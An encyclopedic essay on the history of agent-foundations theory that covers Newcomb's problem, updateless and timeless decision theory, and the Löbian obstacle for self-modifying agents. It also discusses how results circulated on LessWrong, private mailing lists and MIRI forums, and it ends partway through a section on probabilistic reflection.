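# Public exchange in the history of agent-foundations theory

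## The problems of agent foundations and the places where they were discussed

Agent foundations is the theoretical study of ideal reasoning, decision and self-trust for agents that, like all real agents, are part of their own environment. Other agents can predict them, sometimes by going through the same reasoning. They must often act before they have finished a calculation, and they have to rely on conclusions that they, or successors they have built, will reach later. Standard decision theory treats the agent as if it stood outside the situation it is judging, with fixed options and unlimited time to work out what its beliefs imply. Researchers in agent foundations look for definitions and theorems that would still hold without these assumptions.

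For years, the main employer of these researchers was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit called the Singularity Institute until 2013. MIRI wanted foundations for machine intelligence that would stay reliable even in a system that could modify itself and solve problems better than its developers could. The work is mostly logic, probability and philosophy. Most of it appeared on open forums, but some circulated on a private mailing list, stayed confidential for a time or fell under a nondisclosure policy. The field is therefore a useful case for studying whether a small theoretical community can make progress when its results circulate privately.

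### Choosing when someone has predicted the choice

The philosopher Robert Nozick presented Newcomb's problem in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who had devised it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, from the entry *Causal Decision Theory*, an agent may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one, which holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left the box empty. The agent knows all of this.

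| | Forecast: opaque box only | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes is that the million is either already there or not, and taking both pays $1,000 more either way. The argument for taking one is that people who do so almost always leave with $1 million, while people who take both almost always leave with $1,000.

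Behind these arguments lie different ways of computing expected utility, the average value of an act's outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Evidential decision theory weights each state S by its probability conditional on the act A:

EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) · U(A and S)

If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, the expected payoff is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. The predictor's accuracy only has to exceed 0.5005 for one box to do better, if utility is simply money. Many readers of *Scientific American* had calculated this break-even point, and it appears in Gardner's 1974 column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, in which Nozick answered their letters.

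Causal decision theory replaces P(S | A) with the probability that S would obtain if the agent did A. The forecast has already been made and the act cannot change it, so this probability is the same for both acts. If q is the agent's probability that the million is in the box, taking one box is worth $1,000,000q and taking both is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000, so the agent takes both whatever q is.

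Evidential and causal decision theory each have an embarrassing case. Nozick tested the evidential rule by imagining a man who does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died young of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also produces a taste for scholarship. The man would enjoy academic life more than professional baseball whether or not he has the gene. Under the evidential rule he should still play baseball, because choosing scholarship would be evidence that he is going to die of the disease. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", because the man's choice of career cannot change who his father is. Critics of the causal rule point out that its followers come away from Newcomb's problem with less money. Its defenders reply that the problem rewards irrationality. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they can also concede that a rational person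 would prepare for the problem by cultivating a disposition to take one box, while insisting that taking both is the rational act once the boxes are on the table. Updateless decision theory, a proposal from agent foundations, starts from this difference between the best act and the best policy.

The same problem can arise without a superhuman predictor. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If two isolated players know that they think alike, each player's cooperation is strong evidence that the other will cooperate, but it has no effect on the other's choice.

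### Assigning a probability to an unproved statement

Newcomb suggested a variant, which Nozick reported in the same column. The predictor writes down an integer, and the agent receives the million only if the integer is prime. Someone who believes in backward causation might hold that the agent's choice affects which number the predictor wrote, but nobody would hold that it affects whether that number is prime. An agent who has not worked out whether the number is prime still has to act on some estimate of the answer.

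Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this kind of ignorance. Its rules assign probability 1 to every logical truth and 0 to every contradiction, so a perfect Bayesian reasoner, one who revises beliefs strictly by those rules, would already know whether any given number is prime. *Welcome, new contributors!* (2015), a post on a forum that MIRI helped to build, calls this assumption impossible in any interesting universe, even one that contains only arithmetic.

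A realistic reasoner makes estimates instead. For example, someone picks a 40-digit number at random and asks how likely it is to be prime. Roughly one 40-digit number in 91 is prime, so that is a sensible first answer. If the number turns out to be odd, the estimate rises to about 1 in 46. If it is also not divisible by 3 or 5, the estimate rises to about 1 in 24. Everything the reasoner learned already followed from the digits. These estimates are useful, but they break the rules of probability, because the reasoner is certain of the axioms of arithmetic and uncertain of something those axioms settle. This condition is called logical uncertainty, and the open problem was to say what makes one way of handling it better than another.

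### Trusting a reasoner like oneself

Suppose a program presses a button only after proving, in some formal system T, that pressing it is safe. The program must decide whether to hand control to a faster program that follows the same rule with the same T. Checking every proof the faster program will find would make the handover pointless, so the first program needs a general guarantee that any button T proves safe is safe.

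Logicians write □P for "P is provable in T", where T is a sufficiently strong theory such as Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. The guarantee then has the form □P → P. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, limits when T can supply it. If T proves "if P is provable, then P", then T already proves P. The theorem also has a version that T can prove about itself:

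□(□P → P) → □P

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* notes that Peano Arithmetic can prove □P → P only when it already proves P. The older program can therefore guarantee that the newer one is safe only for buttons that T already proves safe without relying on trust.

The result does not make formal proofs unreliable, since everything that Peano Arithmetic proves is true of the whole numbers. A mathematician looking at the system from outside can say so, but the system cannot establish this from within. If P is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, then □P → P amounts to "T does not prove that 0 = 1", which means that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, any T that proves this also proves that 0 = 1. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. An agent that acts on proofs therefore cannot have the most natural form of self-trust.

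### Where researchers discussed these problems

The earliest discussions took place on general mailing lists. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* traces forerunners of updateless decision theory to messages that Wei Dai, who later proposed it, sent to everything-list, a list about theories of everything, in January 1999 and March 2006. In February 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (later MIRI), started LessWrong, a group blog with open comments that became the main place to discuss this kind of decision theory. A private mailing list, the decision-theory workshop, was also active by April 2010. Researchers also met in person at MIRI's workshops, and outsiders learned of the results when a participant wrote them up, as Vladimir Slepnev did on LessWrong in September 2013.

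Agent foundations got its own site when Fallenstein (2014) opened the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum on 4 November 2014 with the post *Welcome!*. Anyone could read the forum, but only invited members could post or comment. Many of its early users came from what *Welcome, new contributors!* calls "a closed email group on decision theory", and MIRI wanted the new site to be transparent and to let newcomers find it and join directly. After the public launch, announced on 18 March 2015 in MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015), outsiders could also submit links to their own work, which became publicly visible once two members had liked them.

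The Alignment Forum replaced that site. It covers AI alignment in general (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), and agent foundations is one of several approaches. A beta version opened in July 2018, and Habryka (2018) announced the full launch and the transfer of the older forum's posts on 29 October in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*. Only the forum's 50 to 100 members could post directly, but every post and comment also appeared on LessWrong, where anyone could reply. According to the forum's later FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, non-members have been able to submit work for review since August 2021.

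### Degrees of circulation

These venues differ in who sees a result and when. Four degrees cover the cases in the field's history.

| Degree | Who sees the result | When outsiders see it |
|---|---|---|
| Open posting | Anyone | At once |
| Invited group | Members of a list or workshop | When a member repeats it in public |
| Confidentiality until a write-up | The team and readers it picks | When the planned paper appears |
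| Indefinite non-disclosure | People inside the institute | Only if someone decides to release it |

MIRI's 2018 policy of keeping results internal by default belongs in the last row. Both forums count as open posting, although neither let everyone post. In the first months of the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a reader without an invitation who saw an error there had to point it out somewhere else.

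Results can also stay private without anyone wanting secrecy, as causal decision theory did at first. In a 1972 letter to the philosopher David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker proposed using "what would happen if" probabilities. The idea became public six years later, when Allan Gibbard and William Harper elaborated it in print. In 2014, Fallenstein described a similar backlog at MIRI, where several results remained unwritten because explaining their importance to outsiders took more work than writing down the mathematics.

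### Errors in a field without experiments

In an experimental science, measurements can show that a theory is wrong regardless of anyone's opinion. Agent foundations has mostly lacked such a check, so it relies on readers to notice errors. How much it matters who reads the work depends on where the error is.

A faulty proof contains a step that does not follow. Any reader with enough training can find it, and a closed group of good mathematicians has a fair chance of finding it without outside help.

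A faulty definition is harder to catch than a faulty proof, because every theorem about the definition may be correct. The evidential formula for expected utility contains no algebraic error. Nozick objected that it fails to capture what makes a choice rational, and he reached this objection by thinking of a case that the formula handles absurdly. He had formulated the rule himself, so an author can sometimes find such a case alone. But there is no clear point at which to stop looking, and people with different habits of thought will try different cases.

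A research group may find a poor choice of problem the hardest error to see, since people tend to join because they already think the problem worth solving. Some people have always doubted that Newcomb's problem is worth solving. Gardner reports that of the first 148 letters from readers, 89 favoured one box, 37 favoured both, 13 called the conditions impossible or inconsistent, and four denied that such a predictor could exist. Opinion also varies between groups. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 31 percent of 1,071 philosophers leaned towards one box and 39 percent towards two. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* puts the split among the survey's 48 decision theorists at 21 percent to 73 percent. These figures suggest that a group's membership can determine which of its assumptions anyone thinks to challenge, though they do not show which answer is right.

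In March 2015, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum's rules on what counted as a good problem excluded anything that "cannot (yet) be usefully formalized or modeled mathematically". In the LessWrong discussion *New forum for MIRI research*, an outside reader objected that this could rule out the work of finding a formulation in the first place, and might encourage "cargo cult formalization", mathematics that looks rigorous but isn't. The passage's author rewrote it in response.

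More readers do not automatically mean better criticism. Nozick complained that the letter-writers who favoured both boxes made almost no attempt to diagnose the other side's mistake. Openness can also hinder specialists, and *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* (2018) justified restricted membership by the need for focused technical discussion. Löb's theorem owes its published form to a single reader. The logician Leon Henkin had asked in 1952 about a sentence that asserts its own provability, and Löb showed that such a sentence is provable. A footnote in his paper, *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, records that an earlier version dealt only with Henkin's question and that the referee suggested the more general formulation, which is the one relevant to self-trust. A closed group can also recruit a referee if it knows what kind of judgement it lacks. Open posting works better when nobody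 knows that in advance, as is often the case with a doubtful definition or a badly chosen problem.

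## Updateless decision theory on an open forum and a private mailing list, 2009–2011

In the summer of 2009, contributors to LessWrong often referred to timeless decision theory (TDT), which Yudkowsky had developed but not written up. Wei Dai saw "little hope" that Yudkowsky would publish it soon, so on 13 August he posted an alternative, updateless decision theory (UDT), in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). UDT combined ideas from the forum with some of Dai's own.

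### Timeless decision theory before its publication

A TDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of the abstract calculation it is carrying out, wherever that calculation is carried out. In Newcomb's problem, an accurate predictor has in effect gone through the agent's reasoning in advance, so the agent treats the prediction and its own choice as results of the same calculation and takes only the opaque box. Yudkowsky represented this by adding nodes for logical facts, such as what a given calculation returns, to causal networks (diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects).

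In August 2009, readers had to piece together timeless decision theory (TDT) from scattered comments. One of them complained under Dai's post that people were discussing TDT as though they knew what it was, when Yudkowsky had not published it. Within a week Yudkowsky posted an outline of the theory's ingredients, but in a later thread one critic said that unpublished work does not count, and another called the theory "vaporware". Yudkowsky answered that he had explained it well enough for Dai and others to understand, that he had little patience with academic rules about publication, and that he was prioritizing a book. Vladimir Nesov, another regular contributor, thought a journal unnecessary but a clear, self-contained explanation essential. Dai agreed that a journal was unnecessary; a cryptographic design he had posted only to a mailing list and his own homepage had collected more than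 eighty citations.

Dai's main objection was that he understood TDT well enough to get research ideas from it but not well enough to look for flaws, which he thought a scientific publication should let a reader do. If the theory had a flaw, people trying to reconstruct it from an outline would get stuck and could not tell whether the mistake was Yudkowsky's or their own. Yudkowsky replied that he already knew of a couple of flaws, one of which Dai had fixed. He added that his central equation contained a "black box" he had not formalised, and that he could not yet say rigorously how logical facts entered the causal network. He argued that putting the theory in symbols would only have hidden these gaps. This is a reasonable defence of an informal outline, but it does not answer Dai's objection, because Yudkowsky would still be the person best placed to find further flaws. Timelines Wiki dates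 Yudkowsky's paper on TDT to 2010.

### Counterfactual mugging

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), posted on LessWrong on 19 March, introduced the problem that most clearly separates UDT from TDT. Omega, a perfectly honest predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, so the agent will get nothing in return for the $100.

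Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After tails, paying simply costs $100. Causal and evidential agents both refuse then, although both would have promised to pay if asked early enough. A causal agent would promise only before Omega examines it, because a later promise cannot affect the prediction. An evidential agent would promise at any time until it learns how the coin landed. A TDT agent refuses too, since it also takes the result of the toss into account before choosing. Nesov pointed out that TDT agents have a reason to rewrite themselves as updateless agents.

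The scenario started a long argument on the forum. Within weeks, *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) took up a sceptic's question about where the two 0.5s in the calculation come from. These probabilities describe the uncertainty of someone who has only heard about the game, whereas the agent facing Omega knows that the coin landed tails. A person building an agent would want it to pay because the builder does not know how the coin will land, but it is harder to explain why the agent should still want to pay once it knows. Perhaps it still cares about the world in which the coin landed heads. Or perhaps it cares only about this world but follows a fixed rule about which acts are right, and paying is right under that rule. The mathematics of UDT is compatible with either reading. An agent that suspects it may be Omega's simulation has a more ordinary reason to pay, since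 its answer could then earn the $10,000.

### How the first version works

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai asked what the decision algorithm of an AI should be if the AI has access to its own source code. Call the algorithm S. Its input X contains all of the AI's memories and sensory data, and its output Y is a decision. The designer supplies a list of programs, P₁, P₂ and so on, each of which is a candidate description of the universe, and a utility function U over the ways in which those programs could run. Some of the programs contain S, as the universe contains the AI. When S receives X, the first version of the theory, UDT1, works as follows:

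1. It considers each possible output Y.
2. For each Y, it estimates how all the programs would run if S returned Y on input X. A subroutine that Dai called "mathematical intuition" supplies a probability M(X, Y, E) for every combined history E.
3. It computes an expected utility for each output, which McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes as EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E), summing over all E.
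4. It returns the output with the highest expected utility.

The algorithm uses its input X only to determine which runs of S the decision controls, never to rule out a possible world. If a program never runs S on X, and nothing in it depends logically on S's output on X, then it contributes equally to every option and does not affect the comparison.

Dai wrote counterfactual mugging as a short program in which the agent starts with $100. If Omega predicts perfectly, an agent that pays ends with $0 when Omega asks and $10,100 when it does not, for an average of $5,050. An agent that refuses keeps $100 either way. Even if Omega is much less reliable, paying has the higher average as long as it raises the probability of receiving the prize by more than one percentage point.

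Dai used an urn of five red and five white balls to answer the worry that an agent that never updates can't learn. The agent sees the balls drawn one at a time, without replacement. Before each draw, it states a probability that the ball will be red and receives a logarithmic score. The policy with the best average score over all possible orders is to state the proportion of red balls among those left, which is 1/2 at first and 4/9 if the first ball was red. A Bayesian would give the same numbers, but the UDT agent finds them by working out which answer to each possible history gives the best average score.

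If another program always returns the same output as S, choosing the output of S also determines the other program's output. This is how a UDT agent can cooperate with an exact copy of itself in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Dai acknowledged that UDT1 lacked a faithful way to translate human preferences into preferences about programs. It also lacked the mathematical intuition, which has to assign probabilities to logical statements. In another thread he remarked that nobody knew how to do this even for a simple statement like P = NP, an open question in computer science. Readers could therefore examine how UDT1 used its probabilities but not calculate what it would do in a hard case.

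### The fault that Dai corrected

One contributor to an early discussion praised Dai's theory for reaching the right decision locally, without settling a whole strategy in advance. This local approach turned out to be flawed, because Dai had wrongly assumed that S would arrive at the best overall strategy by choosing the best output for each input separately. In February 2010 he reported a counterexample and a correction in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*.

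One copy of an agent receives the input 1, and another copy receives the input 2. Each must choose A or B without communicating. If they choose differently, each gets $10, and otherwise neither gets anything. Both copies want the largest total.

Copy 1 must work out what would happen if S returned A on input 1. That depends on what S returns on input 2, which copy 2 is trying to work out by the same method. Nothing in UDT1 distinguishes the two cases, so if copy 1 finds A and B equally good and breaks the tie by choosing A, copy 2 does the same, and they get nothing.

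The corrected version, UDT1.1, evaluates every complete mapping from inputs to outputs, chooses the best one, and only then applies that mapping to the input it has received.

| Output on input 1 | Output on input 2 | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two mappings still tie, but the tie is now harmless because both copies go through the same list and break the tie by the same rule, such as taking whichever mapping comes first. Copy 1 then returns A and copy 2 returns B. In McAllister's notation, the algorithm maximises EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E), where f is now a whole mapping instead of a single output.

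The same fault can appear without a tie. Suppose that someone shows an agent the result of a coin toss and lets it choose $10 or $20, but pays only if the agent would have made the same choice after the opposite result. If the agent initially expects that it would take $10 in the other case, UDT1 may recommend taking $10 in this one. UDT1.1 compares whole policies and so selects $20.

Dai wrote that he had found the counterexample himself. Nesov later mentioned that he had described the same "general coordination problem" on the private mailing list. Forum readers could not check when, so the public record does not show who saw the difficulty first. A commenter on Dai's original post had also come close to the correction, suggesting that S should return whatever its creator, given unlimited time, would have entered for X in a complete table of the best answers. The commenter was trying to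 solve a different puzzle, whether two AIs would cooperate.

Nesov doubted that the example showed a fault, arguing that the mathematical intuition need not treat the two copies symmetrically. McAllister supported UDT1 by constructing an intuition in which copy 1 is certain that copy 2 will choose B and copy 2 is certain that copy 1 will choose A, so each picks the option that wins the money. Nesov called this cheating, because anyone free to choose the agent's intuition can make the agent do anything, including the worst possible thing. McAllister responded by deriving a winning intuition from general conditions, chiefly that the agent must be right about what would have happened had it chosen otherwise. He suspected that this condition would need to become much subtler for other problems. Their dispute depended on what a reasonable mathematical intuition would believe, a question that Dai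 had left open in 2009 and nobody could yet answer. UDT1.1 solves the example without answering it, because each complete mapping already determines the payoff.

Open posting also attracted people who could explain the theory. One newcomer thought that the "AI-noise" in Dai's post risked obscuring a simple mathematical lesson, and restated the idea without that noise in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010). McAllister's formal note followed a year later.

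But public posts did not always reach the people they concerned. In 2013 Yudkowsky objected that UDT placed the agent in a bubble separate from its environment. Dai replied that he had designed UDT to avoid this and that none of his versions had the structure Yudkowsky described. He thought other projects had kept Yudkowsky away from the discussions. Another contributor was surprised, having assumed that posting all the work on LessWrong counted as communicating it.

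### A problem from the private list

Some of the same people also wrote to each other on the private decision-theory-workshop list. In April 2010 Gary Drescher, who had discussed Newcomb's problem in a book, proposed a variant of it there called "agent simulates predictor". In the usual version, the predictor can out-think the agent. Drescher instead gave the agent more computing power than the predictor, which had only a general understanding of how the agent reasons.

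The agent simulates the predictor in full and learns what the forecast was. It then treats the forecast as fixed in its calculations, so it takes both boxes. The predictor can follow this argument without simulating anything, so it forecasts two boxes and leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. A weaker agent that could not run the simulation might have taken one box and received $1,000,000.

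UDT1.1 still has this problem. It does not update on observations, but the simulated forecast is the result of a calculation, and the mathematical intuition treats that result as certain under every policy. Dai had noticed a similar problem in an early LessWrong thread about a Prisoner's Dilemma with sequential moves. If the second player can compute the first player's move, no uncertainty remains to link the two decisions, so the second player defects. The first player expects this and also defects. Dai observed that the theory did not let the agent choose how its mathematical intuition works, and added the case to his "pile of unsolved problems". Drescher later credited Dai and others for such scenarios and said that he had distilled them into his version. Discussion on the private list thus refined a problem that Dai had already raised in public.

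Vladimir Slepnev posted Drescher's problem on LessWrong on 19 May 2011, thirteen months after it reached the list. Some readers had asked what the list was doing, and he offered the problem as an example, with Drescher's permission, and added his own formal version. He asked whether LessWrong could produce the insights such problems needed, or whether the list's members should "keep working as a small clique".

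Someone familiar with the list replied in favour of moving to the forum. They wrote that the clique was "barely active" and could go for weeks or a month between emails. They thought an open discussion would lower the average standard but probably bring in more good contributions overall. The one advantage they saw in the list was that the Singularity Institute did not run it. Another reader, who had never commented on Slepnev's posts for lack of recent mathematical training, said the posts were their reason for staying on the site.

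Other replies challenged the problem itself:

- One commenter thought it ill-posed, because a predictor should be allowed to examine only the agent's strategy, meaning what it does after each observation, and not the decision theory that produced the strategy.
- Another pointed out that the formal version did not specify what happens if the predictor fails to find a proof either way.
- A third considered the contest unfair, since the predictor could assume that the agent's reasoning was consistent, while the agent could not safely assume the same about the predictor.

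These comments tested the formulation, which the list's members had been able to discuss among themselves for a year, though none gave UDT a way to win. An attentive outsider can raise the question about missing proofs without knowing the history of the subject. The complaint about strategies is more fundamental, because accepting it would exclude all problems in which a predictor reasons about how an agent thinks.

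Slepnev also reported that Dai had a tentative theory that solved the problem, but joked that the margin and his own brain were too small to contain it. According to Timelines Wiki, Dai proposed a version called UDT2 on the list in 2011. Slepnev gave the first public description in September 2013, and Dai gave his own in a comment the following January. Nobody appears to have kept it secret on purpose. In November 2016, commenting on a proposal on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, Dai noted that he had suggested something similar as UDT2 in 2011 and that others had done so too. Researchers had evidently been reinventing the idea. The private list was not the only reason, since by 2016 the idea had been public for three years, though only in workshop notes and a comment.

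### Dai and Nesov on whether to work in secret

The list was private largely by habit. In 2011 Dai and Nesov discussed on LessWrong whether decision theory might be dangerous enough to justify deliberate secrecy, or no research at all. Dai said he had mostly stopped working on decision theory because it seemed to help unsafe AI as much as safe AI. He argued that even a complete decision theory would do little to bring about safe AI, which would require solutions to many other problems, while an unsafe system might need only a decision theory that was good enough. He preferred to wait for whole brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer) or some way of enhancing human intelligence, after which researchers would have a better chance.

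Nesov thought decision theory was inseparable from the rest of the theory of safe AI because it helped to clarify what beliefs and preferences are. If everyone stopped developing that theory, he wrote, "we lose automatically". In a later comment he doubted that a few people's silence would slow anyone else down, and raised the possibility of continuing the work without publishing the results. He rejected secrecy for the time being because he thought the community was too weak to close itself off and its ideas were too feeble to pose a significant risk, but he expected that secrecy would probably become appropriate later.

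Dai replied that the few people in question made up a large share of everyone trying to get decision theory right for AI, so their choices might matter more than Nesov supposed. He cited AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, as an example. He thought it would fail because of its faulty decision theory, and that the people trying to build practical versions had not realised this. He also thought that even secret work might do more harm than good, because secrets are hard to keep and withholding results reduces their benefit, so a researcher might do better to choose another subject.

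They disagreed partly about how much influence a small group has, which neither could measure. Nesov's condition for secrecy, that a group have enough capable members to find its own mistakes, is easier to apply. By that standard, a list that could go weeks without a message was not ready for secrecy.

### The problems that remain

Dai returned to the subject on 13 September 2023 in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. He was no longer sure that UDT was "even on the right track", and he listed seven difficulties, most of which he considered wide open. He also thought that academic philosophers might have taken more interest if MIRI had presented the work as a source of new puzzles rather than as an advance. He soon partly withdrew this criticism, because MIRI had sent him drafts of its paper on functional decision theory, a variant of UDT, and he did not recall objecting.

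Several of the difficulties go back to the debates of 2009–2011. Researchers still have no agreed definition of what would follow if an algorithm returned something other than its actual output, a question Dai had left to mathematical intuition. A natural response to "agent simulates predictor" is logical updatelessness, in which the agent chooses its policy as if it had not yet done certain calculations. Nobody has made the obvious version work. It also runs into commitment races, in which each agent gains by binding itself before it has thought about what the others will do.

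Other items concern the theory's scope. UDT's utility function ranks the histories of whole worlds, so it leaves out values that refer to "me" or "now", which humans seem to have. The theory also assumes that an agent can read its own source code. Humans cannot, and it is unclear how they should judge whether their decisions are linked to someone else's. Dai also doubted UDT's treatment of anthropic reasoning, which concerns what to infer from one's own existence or position. UDT treats disagreements about this as differences in preference but does not explain where the preferences come from.

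Dai's hardest challenge to the claim that UDT is an improvement is a population of mostly UDT agents, with a few causal agents whom nobody can identify. Random pairs play a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose, for illustration, that mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. If 90 percent of the population follows UDT, those agents do best by cooperating, and average 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. The causal agents defect and average 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. A causal agent in this population therefore has no reason to adopt UDT. This is awkward for UDT because its appeal rests partly on its followers getting better results.

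Vanessa Kosoy, who develops a theory of learning agents called infra-Bayesianism, replied that the list reduced to two questions within her research. Dai asked what her agents would do in a game between two of them and one causal agent. While working out an answer, Kosoy found errors in some of her earlier claims and corrected them in the thread. She had said that her agents always reach an outcome that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off. In fact, three identical agents all cooperate, but three sufficiently different ones may all defect. She still regarded the intuition behind UDT as largely justified, and Dai still regarded most of the problems as wide open. Another reply came from a researcher who had spent several months with Abram Demski trying to formalise logical updatelessness.

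The sequence that begins with *UDT1.01* (2024) returns to the difference between the two early versions of UDT, which still needs explaining. In the discussion, a reader who had believed that Dai's original theory already optimised the whole policy accepted the correction after Dai quoted his 2010 post. Researchers also study when an agent that could change its own design would keep it, the test that TDT fails in counterfactual mugging. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski argues that a desirable property will not generally survive such changes on its own. Every other property that the argument for its survival relies on must survive too, so researchers usually need to examine the agent's whole design.

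## The Löbian obstacle and the attempts to get around it

An agent that can rewrite itself, or build a replacement, has to decide whether to trust the result. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who worked at Google, studied a simplified case in which the agent trusts only formal proofs. Paul Christiano, then at Berkeley, and Mihály Bárász, also at Google, helped them refine the work at a MIRI workshop in November 2012, and another workshop followed in April 2013. Yudkowsky then released *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), a draft of about 20,000 words, on LessWrong. He warned that nobody had reviewed it and asked readers to report mathematical errors.

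The draft calls agents "tiling" if they approve successors of the same design, goals included, so that the pattern repeats. Although Yudkowsky did not expect real AI systems to run on proofs alone, he was worried about risks that accumulate. If an agent rewrites itself 1,000 times, and each rewrite has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of corrupting its goals, the chance of at least one corruption is about 63 percent. Statistical testing leaves a risk of this kind at every step, but proof avoids it if the axioms are true, because then all the theorems are true too, however many steps there are.

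### How the obstacle arises

Let G be the statement that agent A's goal is achieved, and let T be a formal system such as Peano Arithmetic plus axioms about A's surroundings. A performs an action b only if T proves b → G. One of A's possible actions is to build a successor, B, that follows the same rule with the same T. A cannot list B's future actions in advance.

To build B, agent A has to prove that building B leads to G. With □ standing for "T proves", its reasoning runs as follows:

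1. A can read B's code, so it can prove that B will perform an action b only if □(b → G).
2. To conclude that B will achieve the goal, A needs b → G itself, for whichever b B performs.
3. A therefore needs □(b → G) → (b → G) for every b that B might choose.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this for a particular b only if T already proves b → G.

A is therefore in the same position as the button-pressing program. It can approve B only for actions that it could have approved alone, and this limit is called the Löbian obstacle. If T did prove the formula in step 3 for every b, it would also prove that every action achieves the goal, including the disastrous ones, and the rule would permit them all.

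One reader suggested that A need only check that B acts only on proofs in T and that any successor B builds has the same restriction. A can check this, and it then knows that every later action will come with a proof that the action is safe. But it still cannot conclude that any of those actions is safe, because Löb's theorem blocks that step. The obstacle applies only to proofs that A has not seen. If B hands over a finished proof, A can check it line by line and accept the conclusion.

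### Why a chain of weaker systems runs out

A stronger system can prove a weaker one sound. Let T₁ be T with added axioms stating that whatever T proves is true. An agent using T₁ can approve a successor that uses T, but not one that uses T₁. Adding similar axioms about T₁ gives T₂, and so on. An agent that starts with T₁₀ can hand over to one with T₉, but after ten handovers the current agent has only T and cannot approve any successor. Each agent also accepts less mathematics than the one that built it, whereas a self-improving system needs the opposite. Starting at an infinite level does not help, because such levels are indexed by ordinals, and any descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

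Herreshoff found a way to define an endless list of systems, which became known as the consistency waterfall. Each system Tₙ includes an axiom that says, roughly, "if no number up to n encodes a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory, then whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true". For any particular n, Tₙ can verify the condition by a finite calculation, so it can prove that whatever the next system proves is true.

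However, the agents may put off their work forever. Suppose they want someone to eventually press a button. The agent using Tₙ knows that the next agent will do something that provably achieves the goal, because pressing the button at once is always an option. It trusts the next agent's system, so it can prove that waiting will also achieve the goal, and it waits. Every later agent can reason in the same way, so it's possible that no one ever presses the button, even though each agent has proved that someone will. MIRI's researchers called this the procrastination paradox. It shows that the systems in the waterfall prove false statements, even though each can be consistent.

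### Parametric polymorphism

Benja Fallenstein proposed hiding the agent's position in the chain from the agent itself. The new system, Tκ, contains a symbol κ (kappa) that stands for some unspecified whole number. For each property φ it has the axiom

□φ(κ) → (κ > 0 → φ(κ − 1))

where □ now means "Tκ proves". If Tκ proves that κ has a property, and κ is not zero, then κ − 1 has that property too.

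The agent's rule changes accordingly, so that it acts only if Tκ proves that nothing will go wrong for the next κ steps. A successor that takes over one step later will have proved the same thing from its own starting point. The axiom turns this proof into a guarantee for κ − 1 steps, and the first agent checks the present step itself, for a total of κ. Both agents use the same system and the same rule, so the design tiles.

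Löb's theorem does not apply because a proof about κ yields a conclusion only about κ − 1. The axioms are also true for every value of κ. When κ is 0 they are vacuously true, so all the system's theorems hold at 0. That makes the axioms true when κ is 1, and the same reasoning applies to each larger value in turn.

Since every theorem of Tκ holds when κ is 0, the system can never prove that κ is greater than 0. The agent therefore can't prove that its guarantee lasts for any time at all, and the confidence that κ is large has to come from the people who build it. The method also suits goals of the form "nothing goes wrong before the deadline" better than goals that the agent must achieve eventually, with no fixed deadline.

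In a May 2014 post, a contributor called Squark tried to extend the method by letting the parameter range over ordinals. Squark answered questions about the construction in the comments, and later added a note at the top of the post saying that the ordinal version was wrong. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* includes the post in its list of public tiling work.

### Probabilities in place of truth

Christiano approached the problem through the logician Alfred Tarski's theorem that no consistent and sufficiently expressive language can define its own truth. If it could, it would contain a sentence that means "this sentence is not true". Christiano asked whether a language could instead describe the probabilities that a reasoner assigns to its sentences, including sentences about those probabilities. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) called the answer a "loophole" in Tarski's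 theorem.

Let P(φ) be the probability of a sentence φ, and let P('φ') be the language's own expression for that number. The reflection schema says that, for all rational numbers a and b,

a < P(φ) < b ⇒ P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1

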